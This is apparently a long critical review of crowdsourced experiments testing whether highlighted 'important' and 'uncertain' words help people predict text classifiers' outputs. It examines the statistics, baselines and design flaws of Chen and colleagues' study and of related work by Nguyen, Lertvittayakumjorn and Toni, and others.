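Finally, 71% of workers preferred to see uncertain words. In the main text, Chen and colleagues say workers voted on whether to include uncertain words in addition to important ones. In the appendix, however, question 5 is about which type of explanation "can help you better understand the model prediction". Someone might find important words more helpful and still want to see both, so the two questions could easily get different answers. The appendix does not list the answer options, so it is unclear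 whether workers could choose "both". If the main text's description is right, workers preferred to see both types of words, but the result does not show which type is more useful.

### What Chen and colleagues concluded

Chen and colleagues summarize the prediction scores in a heading, "Humans perform better on understanding uncertainty explanations than label explanations." They take the scores as evidence that uncertain words help users understand a model's predictions. They conclude from the preference vote and the 72.6% figure that uncertainty explanations are "indispensable" to explaining how a model behaves.

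The researchers aimed to show the benefit of displaying both important and uncertain words, which they call a comprehensive explanation, and did not propose replacing one with the other. Showing both could help even if uncertain words were no easier to use than important words, because the two sets give different information about the model. However, the experiment did not test the combined display. Workers predicted the label from one set and the change in confidence from the other, so there is no score for people who saw both sets together.

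The limitations they list concern how they found the words. They used two methods that score single words, and suggest that methods that score larger pieces of text might capture more of the meaning behind a model's uncertainty. They list no limitations of the test with people, but the two tasks are so different that their scores may not support the comparison in the heading.

### Later versions and later work

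Chen and colleagues first posted the paper on January 11, 2022, and revised it on October 8 of that year. The revision contains the human study described here. The tweets in the revision cover 2021 and 2022, so the experiments on tweets, at least in their present form, were probably new. The workshop version has the same table, ratings and conclusions. According to Chen's list of publications, the workshop was on uncertainty in decision making and took place in February 2023 at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conference.

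No published study appears to have repeated the experiment. Other researchers have kept working on explaining uncertainty, but they have not compared the two kinds of word. *CUE* (2023), a framework for interpreting the uncertainty of text classifiers built on pretrained language models, starts from the premise that few studies have examined what makes such classifiers uncertain.

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) have a language model write sentences about the conflicts and agreements in the evidence that make the model unsure of a verdict. In their review of earlier work, they criticize numerical scores and phrases such as "I'm not sure" for not explaining why a model is uncertain, but they do not discuss the proposal to highlight uncertain words. Their human evaluators compared the sentences with those from a simpler prompt,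 so the ratings cannot show whether either set of sentences would work better than highlighted words.

Lee and colleagues review earlier work that used Shapley values to explain predictions and uncertainty, but they do not mention the 2022 experiment either. Their main tests measure how well their method detects ambiguous inputs, not whether a person who sees the ambiguous phrases can predict what the model will do.

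## Whether that experiment shows uncertain words are more helpful

The scores don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that people understand uncertainty explanations better than label explanations. Workers answered a different and probably easier question with the uncertain words, and nobody answered either question without highlights. The experiment gives some support to the weaker claim that people can recognise words that count against a label. The baselines, confidence intervals and sample sizes below are not in the paper but follow from its reported numbers.

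### Different questions

The scores for important and uncertain words don't show which kind is more helpful, because one comes from guessing labels and the other from predicting changes in confidence. Similarly, if a class scored 76% on a geography test with one textbook and 82% on a history test with another, the scores wouldn't show that the history textbook was better.

A mistake by the classifier can also make the label question nearly impossible and the confidence question easier. RoBERTa labeled the comment that begins "You are so full of shit" as "nontoxic". A sensible reader guessing the label will answer "toxic" and lose the point. Once told that the label is "nontoxic", the same reader can easily believe, correctly, that deleting a couple of words would make the classifier more confident.

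The order of the questions may have mattered too. If workers answered them in the order listed, they had already read the text and rated the important words before they saw any uncertain words. Part of the score for uncertain words could then come from having seen the important words, or from a second look at the text.

A fair comparison would need four groups of workers: one that sees no highlights, one that sees important words, one that sees uncertain words and one that sees both. Every group would answer both the label question and the confidence question about the same texts, so the difference between groups on the same question would measure the effect of the highlights. Uncertain words can help with the label question, because with two classes a word that lowers the confidence points to the other label. If someone knows that "dreadful" made the classifier less sure, they can infer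 that the label was "positive". Important words can help with the confidence question, because they show which evidence the classifier relied on.

### "Yes" was usually the right answer

The confidence question was whether removing the highlighted words could "further increase" the classifier's confidence. If workers had seen one uncertain word at a time, chosen by leave-one-out, "yes" would have been correct by definition.

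Workers saw two or three words at a time, so "no" could sometimes be correct. This can happen in three ways:

- **The words interact.** Suppose a classifier labels a review "negative" with a confidence of 0.67, and treats the phrase "not bad" as slightly negative. Deleting "not" leaves "bad" and raises the confidence to 0.83. Deleting "bad" leaves "not" and raises it to 0.73. Deleting both removes a slightly negative phrase, and the confidence falls to 0.65. Both words are uncertain words, but the correct answer is "no".
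- **Too few words have negative scores.** If every word in a short text supports the label, even the lowest-ranked words have positive scores, and deleting them lowers the confidence. By the paper's definition such a text has no uncertain words, but Chen and colleagues don't say what they showed workers in this case.
- **The score is an average.** A word chosen by sampling Shapley can lower the confidence in most subsets of the text but raise it in the full text.

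Interactions between features may be common. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) found that predictive uncertainty comes mainly from second-order effects, which include these interactions. Their method explains uncertainty through these effects instead of giving each feature a separate score.

Chen and colleagues do not report how often "yes" was correct. Deleting the uncertain words raised the classifier's confidence in all seven of their printed examples, but they presumably chose clear ones. Better evidence comes from the first version of the paper, *Explaining Prediction Uncertainty of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen and Ji, 2022), which has no human study. Chen and Ji took texts that the classifiers had labeled correctly with less than 80% confidence and deleted the uncertain words one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. On film reviews, confidence peaked on average after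 about 20 deletions for BERT and about 100 for RoBERTa, so deleting two or three words would usually have raised it. On a task with pairs of short sentences, confidence peaked after one to four deletions, so "no" may have been correct more often for short texts such as tweets.

If "yes" was correct every time, the score for uncertain words is simply the percentage of workers who answered "yes". Over all 900 answers, this score was 81.6%, while someone who always answered "yes" without reading anything would have scored 100%. If "yes" was correct 90% of the time, the same strategy would have scored 90%, which equals the highest score in the whole table. A worker who ignored the text and answered "yes" at random nine times out of ten would have scored 82%:

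0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

People also tend to agree with survey questions regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in people. The question that workers saw ended with "or not", which should reduce the effect. But if an experimenter highlights two words and asks whether removing them can change something, the highlighting itself suggests that it can.

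The usual remedy is to include questions where "no" is correct, for instance by highlighting words that support the label in half of the texts. The experimenter can then subtract the percentage of "yes" answers when "no" is correct from the percentage of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct. Someone who always answers "yes" gets 100% − 100% = 0%, and someone who always answers correctly gets 100% − 0% = 100%. Chen and colleagues could calculate this from their existing data if "no" was the correct answer for enough of their texts, but they used only 30 texts for each classifier and task, so there may be only a few.

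### What workers might have scored without highlights

The label question has no built-in bias of this kind, but it also lacks a control condition without explanations. The test sets give a rough idea of what workers could have scored without them.

In the test set, 28,818 of the 31,866 Wikipedia comments (90.4%) are nontoxic. The classifiers were right on about 97% of the comments, so they must have labeled between 87% and 94% of them "nontoxic". Someone who always answered "nontoxic" would therefore match the classifier on roughly 90% of randomly chosen comments. Always giving the same answer does not work for film reviews, because half are positive and half are negative. But a reader who judged every review correctly would match BERT on 91% of them and RoBERTa on 93%.

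| Task | Always giving the more common answer | Always giving the true label | Workers with important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | about 50% | 91–93% | 63–80% |
| Wikipedia comments | about 90% | 97% | 60–87% |
| Senators' tweets | about 53% | 91% | 63–83% |

On the film reviews and the Wikipedia comments, workers did worse than someone using a simple strategy and no explanation. The important words had more chance to help with the tweets, because readers can't always tell a senator's party from one tweet. On the tweets, workers scored well above the 53% they would have got by always giving the same answer, but it is unknown how well they would have done from the tweets alone.

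The choice of texts may be one reason for the low scores. Thirty random comments contain about three toxic ones on average, but the number varies. If each leave-one-out score is based on six texts, as the percentages suggest, the proportion of toxic comments varies more. However, six random comments have only about a 1.4% chance of including three or more toxic ones, so random selection is unlikely to explain BERT's score of 60%. Chen and colleagues may have balanced the two classes without saying so, in which case a constant answer would have scored 50%.

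Another possible reason is that some workers weren't paying attention. Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, tested 564 people and found a lot of inattention even among the site's most highly rated workers. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that Mechanical Turk workers were less likely to pass attention checks than participants from the rival services Prolific and CloudResearch. Chen and colleagues mention no attention checks, and they paid workers $0.30 whether or not their answers were correct.

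Careless workers could also produce a higher score for uncertain words, even if neither kind of highlighting had any effect. A worker who skips the text gets about half of the film review labels right by guessing, but most of the confidence questions right by clicking "yes".

The highlights may also have misled people. For the label question, workers were told to guess "based on the highlighted tokens". With leave-one-out, the words that stood out as important for "nontoxic" included "to", "of" and "the", which don't indicate whether a comment is abusive. Workers who followed the instructions would have been guessing, and would probably have done better by ignoring them and reading the comment. This may partly explain why workers scored higher with sampling Shapley, which chose more meaningful words for the film reviews.

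### Experiments that did include a control

Other researchers have tested highlighted words on the same kinds of text with a control group. Their results give a rough idea of the missing control score, although most of them asked participants for the true label rather than the classifier's.

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge the sentiment of IMDB reviews. Workers were right 78% of the time without highlights, and 82% or 85% of the time with three highlighted words, depending on the method that chose them. If workers who are right 78% of the time make mistakes unrelated to the classifier's, they will match BERT on 73% of reviews and RoBERTa on 74%. For BERT, which was right on 91.3% of reviews, the calculation is:

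0.78 × 0.913 + 0.22 × 0.087 = 0.73

The first term covers reviews that people and the classifier both get right, and the second covers those they both get wrong. People and classifiers share some mistakes, so the true figure is probably a little higher. Chen and colleagues' workers scored about 72% on film reviews with important words highlighted, if the answers were split between the two scoring methods as the percentages imply. This is about what Schmidt and Biessmann's workers would have scored with no highlights.

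The highlights could even have lowered the score. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, ran a similar test on another crowdsourcing site, Toloka. People judged 87% of IMDB reviews correctly without highlights and 80% with them. Zafar and colleagues highlighted 10% of each text, which is about 23 words in a review of average length, far more than two or three. They suggest that highlights may not help on a task that people already find easy. Highlights raised accuracy in one experiment and lowered it in the other, so we can't assume that the missing control score was lower than the score with important words.

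The closest comparison for the Wikipedia comments is *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), which used the same collection but sampled toxic and nontoxic comments equally. Mechanical Turk workers predicted how many earlier readers had found each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. Without highlights, 54% of their answers were correct and 43% matched the classifier's. With highlights, 51% were correct and 44% matched. Neither difference was statistically significant.

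The highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. Workers missed more toxic comments (35% instead of 28%) and raised fewer false alarms (13% instead of 18%). Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. Their classifier often highlighted nothing in comments it labeled harmless, which was also a clue. Chen and colleagues highlighted words in every comment, so their workers had no such clue.

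People can judge the sentiment of film reviews fairly well from only a few words. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), 30 students guessed the sentiment of 50 IMDB reviews from ten key words per review, without seeing the reviews themselves. When they gave an answer, they were right 83% to 90% of the time, depending on how the words were chosen. They were undecided in 8% to 19% of cases, and guessing at random in those cases would have made their overall accuracy about 78% to 87%. The test was easier because it used only reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. Even so, the students mostly did better than the Mechanical Turk workers, who had the whole review as well as the highlighted words. Either the two or three words highlighted for the workers were poor clues, or many workers didn't use the information they had.

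### How much of the lead could be luck

With leave-one-out, workers gave 19 correct answers out of 30 about BERT's labels on film reviews, and 26 out of 30 about its confidence. If the 30 answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy would be about 46% to 78% and 70% to 95%. These intervals overlap, even though the difference of 23 percentage points is one of the largest in the table.

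The real uncertainty is greater because the answers aren't independent. Five workers who assess the same text see the same words, and the correct answer is the same for all of them. If the classifier makes an obvious mistake, all five will probably get the label wrong. With only six texts, one such text can lower the score by 17 points.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, gives the formula:

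design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers about each text, and ρ is the correlation between them. With five answers per text and a correlation of 0.3, for example, the design effect is 2.2. Thirty answers then contain about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval for 26 out of 30 widens to about 61% to 96%. If all five workers always gave the same answer, ρ would be 1 and the 30 answers would contain only as much information as six independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that adjusts for this by measuring how much scores within each group vary together. This method needs many groups to work well, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, far more than the six texts used here.

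Answers from one worker about different texts may also be related, since someone who habitually clicks "yes" will do so on every text. Chen and colleagues don't say how many people took part. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking account of each rater's behaviour across items made differences between systems harder to establish. On a toxicity dataset, it raised the ideal number of raters per item from 9 to 20.

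Over all 900 answers to each question, uncertain words led by about 5 points. Treating every answer as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 9 points. With a design effect of 2.2, the interval is roughly 0 to 11 points. The lead might be real, but the data are also compatible with no lead. More data would narrow the interval but would not isolate the effect of the kind of highlighting, because the questions would still be different.

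A proper test would need many more answers. Suppose people predict 72% of a classifier's labels without highlights and 80% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 440 independent answers in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 440

With five workers per text and a design effect of 2.2, this becomes about 970 answers on 194 texts in each group. Detecting a smaller gain takes a much larger sample, about 1,560 independent answers per group for an improvement from 78% to 82%, like the smaller of the two that Schmidt and Biessmann found. Carton and colleagues and Zafar and colleagues both used pilot studies to work out how many participants or answers their main experiments needed.

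Small samples are common in research on language. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 texts in human evaluations and describes most such studies as too small to detect small differences. The differences that small studies do detect are often overestimates, because a difference has to be large to look significant in a small study, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. In Chen and colleagues' table, four of the five largest leads for uncertain words come from leave-one-out, where each score is probably based on only 30 answers.

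### What workers did recognise

A habit of answering "yes" can't easily explain the results for uncertain words by itself. Workers answered about 87% of the confidence questions correctly on film reviews and Wikipedia comments, compared with about 70% on tweets. If "yes" had always been correct and workers had clicked it without looking, they would have scored about the same on all three tasks. Part of the gap may be because "yes" was correct less often on tweets. But the uncertain words in tweets were often words like "the" and "a", so workers who read them carefully could have scored lower than workers who didn't.

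The experiment probably shows that people usually recognise opposing evidence when the words have a clear meaning. If they are told that a classifier is 69% confident that a review is positive, they can see why the word "dreadful" might be lowering its confidence. A display of uncertain words depends on this ability, which is modest and which many readers would have without training.

There is also a good argument for uncertain words that doesn't depend on the scores. Two important words can look the same whether the classifier is 51% or 99% confident. In the John Wayne review, for example, if only the praise were highlighted, readers would have to find for themselves the criticism that explains why RoBERTa was just 51% confident.

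Most workers seem to have wanted this information, since 71% voted for uncertain words. The vote was the last question, and the two before it were about uncertain words, which may have made those words seem more useful. The vote also measures what people like, which can differ from what helps them predict a classifier. Still, it is a reason to think readers would not find the extra highlights annoying or confusing.

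A display designer could reasonably use this study to justify showing uncertain words alongside important ones, at least for texts like film reviews where the opposing words make sense. The study gives no good reason to replace important words with uncertain ones, and it does not show whether either kind helps people predict a classifier better than the plain text does.

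## Crowd tests with random words and with counter-evidence

Two earlier experiments included conditions that Chen and colleagues left out. Nguyen asked crowdworkers to guess a classifier's output from highlighted words, which in some texts were chosen at random. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed people the strongest evidence for and against a prediction the classifier was unsure about.

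### Guessing the output from highlighted words

Nguyen used film reviews (positive or negative) and posts from two online discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. The classifier in the crowd test was a small neural network that was right about 83% of the reviews and 94% of the posts. Nguyen chose the words to highlight in four ways:

- at random
- by leave-one-out
- by LIME, which deletes random sets of words from the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, so that each word's weight in that model becomes its score (Nguyen ran it with 500 and with 5,000 altered copies of each text)
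- by saliency, which uses the gradient of the output to estimate how much a small change in each word's input value would change the prediction

Workers saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed which label the classifier had given it. Five workers answered each question, and each was paid $0.03 per answer. Workers had to pass a quiz first. One question in five was a check with an obvious answer. Nguyen collected 8,100 answers about reviews and 7,200 about posts.

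The sample deliberately contained many of the classifier's mistakes, 62 in 162 reviews and 44 in 144 posts. Someone who named the true class every time would therefore have matched the classifier on 62% of the reviews and 69% of the posts. The table shows how often workers matched it:

| Highlighted words | Film reviews | Discussion posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
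| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Saliency | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Well-chosen words beat random ones by about 33 points on the reviews and 13 to 17 points on the posts. The three best methods differ only slightly, and their ranking changes between the two datasets.

The gain also depended on how many of the highlighted words were chosen by the saliency method. In a test on the reviews, Nguyen replaced some of the ten saliency words with random ones. Workers' accuracy was 86% with no replacements, then 80%, 76%, 74% and 65% as the number of replacements rose from two to eight. It was 53% with ten random words. Their confidence changed much less, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale with random words and 3.7 with the best methods.

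Highlighting 20 words instead of 10 made little difference. With the three best methods, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on the reviews and raised it by 2 to 4 points on the posts. Nguyen suggests that a few strong words can be enough to show a review's sentiment, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more of the text.

Chen and colleagues' results for important words look low compared with these scores. Their workers guessed 63% to 67% of film review labels correctly with leave-one-out, while Nguyen's workers guessed 87% with the same method, even though Nguyen's sample had far more classifier errors. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and reviews were different. Nguyen also highlighted at least ten words, where Chen and colleagues highlighted two or three, and screened out careless workers. Either of these differences could account for much of the gap.

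### Random words are not the same as no highlights

A random-word baseline controls for the presence of coloured words. It doesn't show how well people would do with plain text, because random highlights can make them do worse.

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested this with 1,337 crowdworkers, who answered questions such as whether a product review was about a book. Useful highlights did not make workers significantly more accurate than no highlights, and bad highlights could make them less accurate. On the product reviews, workers did worst when a third of the texts had useful highlights and the rest had useless ones. Workers who saw only useless highlights did better and worked faster. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlights.

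Nguyen's random words seem to have had a similar effect. Workers who saw them chose the review's true sentiment only 56% of the time, although the full review was in front of them. In Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment, people reading film reviews without highlights got 78% right. Borrowing that figure gives a rough estimate of the missing control. The last column below assumes the usual mix of reviews, in which the classifier is right 83% of the time:

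| Highlights on film reviews | Match when classifier is right | Match when classifier is wrong | Match on the usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 91% | 80% | 89% |
| Random words | 57% | 45% | 55% |
| None (estimate) | 78% | 22% | 69% |

On the usual mix, leave-one-out highlights beat random words by 34 points but plain text by only about 20. The 20-point figure is an estimate that draws on different reviews and workers, and it assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Still, it shows why a gain over random words can overstate how much highlights help.

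A random-word condition would also have shown whether the workers in Chen and colleagues' study answered "yes" to the confidence question because of the words or only because of how the question was asked.

### When the highlight gives the answer away

The most impressive of Nguyen's results is that workers predicted the classifier's label 80% of the time on reviews it got wrong. A person who ignored the highlights and judged these reviews correctly would have scored zero, so workers must have inferred the classifier's label from the highlighted words.

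Workers may have learned no more than that from the highlighted words. The explained text was also the test text, so they only had to notice whether the coloured words were mostly praise or mostly complaint. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which a highlighter marks the first word of the text for one class and the second word for the other. Anyone who worked out the code could predict every output without learning anything about the classifier. Nguyen's workers could have picked up such a code, because they saw the correct answers to the check questions. Random words don't reveal the output in this way, so the gain over random words still includes the leakage. Hase and Bansal name Nguyen's study as one of three with this problem. Testing workers on separate texts would have avoided it.

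The design also penalises highlights that reveal something odd about the classifier. In one review that the classifier wrongly called positive, the highlighted words included "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". The classifier had learned from its training reviews to associate those two first names with praise. An explanation ought to expose this sort of quirk, but most workers guessed wrong, since nothing about "clint" suggests a good film.

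Workers also guessed wrong on a post from the atheism group. The classifier confidently predicted "Christianity", and the highlighted words, among them "thank", "mail" and "seminary", were all more common in the Christianity group. Workers read the post, saw that it came from the atheism group and guessed "atheism". Nguyen thinks they would probably have done better if they had also seen the words that counted against the prediction, such as "atheists". This argument for showing uncertain words came four years before Chen and colleagues named them, but Nguyen did not test it on people.

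### Can word deletion replace the crowd?

Crowd tests are slow and cost money, so researchers often score explanations by deleting the highlighted words and checking how the classifier's output changes. Nguyen compared two such measures with the crowd workers' answers.

The switching point is the percentage of a text's words that one must remove, starting with the most important, before the label changes. A low number means the method found the words that mattered. For the film reviews, it was 68% with words chosen at random, 20% with LIME on 500 copies, and between 6% and 7% with the three best methods.

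The other measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), uses the classifier's probability instead of its label:

AOPC = (1 ÷ (K + 1)) × sum over k = 1 to K of [f(x) − f(x without the top k words)]

As before, f is the probability of the class predicted for the full text. Nguyen averaged the result over all the texts and set K to 10. As a smaller example, with K = 3, suppose the confidence starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 as the top three words are removed one by one. The drops from 0.90 are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and their sum divided by 4 is 0.20.

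Nguyen also ran this measure from the other end of the ranking, deleting the words that most opposed the label. This provides the comparison with random deletion that is missing from Chen and colleagues' automatic check, though for a different classifier. The figures below are for leave-one-out, and a negative value means that confidence rose:

| Words deleted | Film reviews | Discussion posts |
|---|---|---|
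| Supporting the label | 0.244 | 0.142 |
| Opposing the label | −0.074 | −0.027 |
| Random | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

Deleting opposing words raised confidence, unlike deleting random words, so the effect of uncertain words is not just an artefact of shortening the text. But in the reviews this effect was only a third as large as that of supporting words, and in the posts only a fifth. Some imbalance is inevitable because a classifier usually picks the label with more evidence behind it.

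Both measures match the crowd results in that random words score badly and LIME scores better with more copies. They are much worse at identifying which individual explanations will work. On the film reviews, the rank correlation between an explanation's AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly was between 0.15 and 0.37, depending on the true class and whether the classifier was right. On the posts it ranged from −0.16 to 0.34, so for one group of posts, a smaller share of workers tended to guess correctly when the explanation had a better AOPC score.

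Nguyen then fitted regressions to all 1,620 review explanations, predicting workers' accuracy from a deletion measure, the classifier's confidence and the type of outcome. The regression explained 18% of the variation when the deletion measure was the switching point and 13% when it was AOPC. These figures may overstate how well the measures predict accuracy, because the 1,620 include the random explanations, which are easy to tell from the rest. Workers also did better when the classifier was more confident, so the low-confidence predictions, which uncertain words are supposed to explain, were harder to guess from important words alone.

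A later crowd test points to a sharper disagreement. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, recruited 800 workers to compare seven explanation methods and random words on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news articles. Workers saw only the top 5 to 40 words, with dots in place of the others, and had to name the text's category. On the film reviews, LIME came last with a score of 39%, below random words at 43%. The best method, integrated gradients, scored 82%. (Workers could answer "I don't know", which is why random words could score below 50%.)

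Yet LIME had come first in published tests of comprehensiveness, a measure much like AOPC. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's score falls when the explanation's words are deleted, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses it among other criteria. Lu and colleagues conclude that methods with good automatic scores do not necessarily help people. That is probably true, but LIME is a weak example of it, because the deletion scores came from other researchers' runs. Lu and colleagues ran LIME with their software's default settings, which may have used too few altered copies. In Nguyen's test, LIME used 5,000 copies and did about as well as any other method.

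### Counter-evidence for uncertain predictions

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people the opposing words, which Nguyen's workers never saw, for the kind of prediction where those words should matter most.

They define evidence as the pieces of text that most support the predicted class, and counter-evidence as the pieces that count against it, so counter-evidence comes from the same end of the ranking as uncertain words. However, some of their methods choose short phrases instead of single words. They also presented counter-evidence to participants as evidence for the other classes, whereas Chen and colleagues presented uncertain words as a reason for low confidence. With two classes, these descriptions are equivalent.

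With three classes, counter-evidence words can suggest different alternatives to the predicted class, just as uncertain words can. One of their examples is a computer science abstract about adapting vectors to artificial intelligence. The classifier gave 55% to mathematics, 34% to physics and 11% to computer science. LIME's top three counter-evidence words were "intelligence", "scalar" and "field". The first suggests computer science, and the other two could easily suggest physics.

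The classifiers were neural networks that sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. For each dataset, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni took 100 texts on which the classifier's confidence was below 70%, half of them classified correctly and half wrongly. Participants saw:

- the predicted class and the probability of every class
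- the top three pieces of evidence
- the top three pieces of counter-evidence

Participants had to name a text's true class without seeing the text, and say whether they were confident. A correct answer earned 1 point if confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question about product reviews. Graduates and postgraduate students in relevant subjects answered the questions about abstracts, with one person per question.

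The study compared nine explanation methods. Two picked words or phrases at random. The five existing methods were LIME and the word and phrase versions of both layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT resembles LRP but traces the difference between the output for the text and the output for a blank input. The other two methods were new. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the phrases that most affected a class, and the other trains decision trees to imitate the final layers of the network and takes the phrases from those trees.

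| Method | Reviews: classifier right | Reviews: classifier wrong | Reviews: all | Abstracts: classifier right | Abstracts: classifier wrong | Abstracts: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.54 | −0.55 | −0.01 | 0.29 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.50 | −0.54 | −0.02 | 0.33 | −0.44 | −0.06 |
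| LRP, phrases | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.47 | −0.53 | −0.03 | 0.28 | −0.44 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.51 | −0.42 | 0.05 | 0.56 | −0.45 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.50 | −0.11 |

Someone who always accepted the classifier's answer would score zero overall, because their gains on the texts it got right would equal their losses on the texts it got wrong. Most of the results are close to this pattern. On the product reviews, even people who saw random words scored about 0.5 when the classifier was right and −0.4 when it was wrong. If they were all confident, they agreed with the classifier roughly three times out of four in both cases. They had been told its prediction, and seeing six short pieces of text rarely led them to reject it.

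The best overall result was 0.17, for LRP phrases on the abstracts, 0.15 higher than for random phrases. With only 100 answers per method, that lead could be partly luck. It came entirely from abstracts that the classifier had got right, where LRP phrases scored 0.60 and random phrases 0.29. When the classifier was wrong, LRP phrases scored −0.26 and random phrases −0.25. LRP phrases seem to have reassured people about correct predictions without helping them catch mistakes. The scores therefore don't support the explanation suggested by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, which is that when the classifier is wrong, LRP's evidence is usually unconvincing, so people notice the counter-evidence, which probably supports the true class.

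This result is discouraging for counter-evidence, but it doesn't show that it is useless. Every participant saw both kinds of evidence, so there is no score for people who saw only the supporting kind. The pieces were also very short. One reviewer complained that a utensil's handles "didn't fit comfortably" in the hand, and LIME selected "comfortably" as evidence that the review was positive. A reader with the full text would have seen that the word was negated.

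### The true class and the predicted class

Participants in this test already knew the classifier's prediction and only had to decide whether to believe it. That takes knowledge of the subject, and a person can know the subject well without knowing anything about the classifier.

In one case the classifier labelled a computer science abstract as physics. LRP's evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", both from machine learning. A participant recognised them and confidently chose computer science. If the participant had been asked which label the classifier gave, the same expertise would have led to the wrong answer.

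In another task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni took predictions with confidence above 90%, showed people the top three pieces of evidence without the text or the label, and asked for the class. This time an answer counted as correct if it matched the classifier's, even when the classifier was wrong. LIME clearly did best, scoring 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts, while random words scored 0.06 and 0.07. Yet LIME scored almost zero in the test with counter-evidence, so the words that helped people identify the classifier's label did not help them decide whether it was right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME found such good words for both sides that people could not decide between them.

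In their remaining task, people compared highlights from a good classifier and a worse one and picked the more reasonable model. On the product reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. On the abstracts, phrases chosen by LRP or DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both classifiers were right. People also tended to prefer whichever model had more text highlighted.

One result in Lu and colleagues' study is hard to interpret because answers were scored against the true class, not the class BERT predicted. Their main test used only texts that BERT had classified correctly, so the two classes were the same. They then repeated the test with misclassified texts and still scored answers against the true class. With LIME's top five words, the crowd identified the true sentiment of only 14 film reviews in 100. A score this low could mean that the explanation succeeded, because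 the words conveyed BERT's wrong label very well, or that it was useless, because they conveyed nothing and people answered "I don't know".

Counter-evidence may still help people make decisions if they can also read the text. In a pilot study for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explaining the classifier's top two classes helped people more than explaining the top class alone, but only when the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore designed an adaptive display that explains the second class only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The same rule would suit Chen and colleagues' uncertain words, since there is little uncertainty to explain when the classifier is 99% confident.

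## Predicting movie review sentiment before and after explanations

Neither Nguyen nor Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested people on text without highlights, so their results don't show how much the highlights helped. Hase and Bansal measured this by testing each participant on the same questions twice, first without explanations and then with them. On movie reviews, none of their five kinds of explanation clearly made people better at predicting the classifier's output, but the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

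### The two tests

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took the tests in person and earned $15 an hour. Each test combined one kind of explanation with one dataset, either short excerpts from film reviews or tabular data about individuals. A second classifier used the tabular data to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

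Ten people took a second test with a different dataset and explanation. Hase and Bansal screened out two people who did badly on a quiz about the procedure and dropped one who finished far too quickly. They analysed 39 tests, about four for each of the ten combinations of dataset and explanation. These tests had 2,166 responses, 1,144 of them about film reviews.

The forward test had four phases:

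1. Participants studied 16 reviews with their true labels and the classifier's outputs.
2. Without looking back, they predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new reviews.
3. They studied the original 16 reviews again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new reviews again. These reviews still had no explanations.

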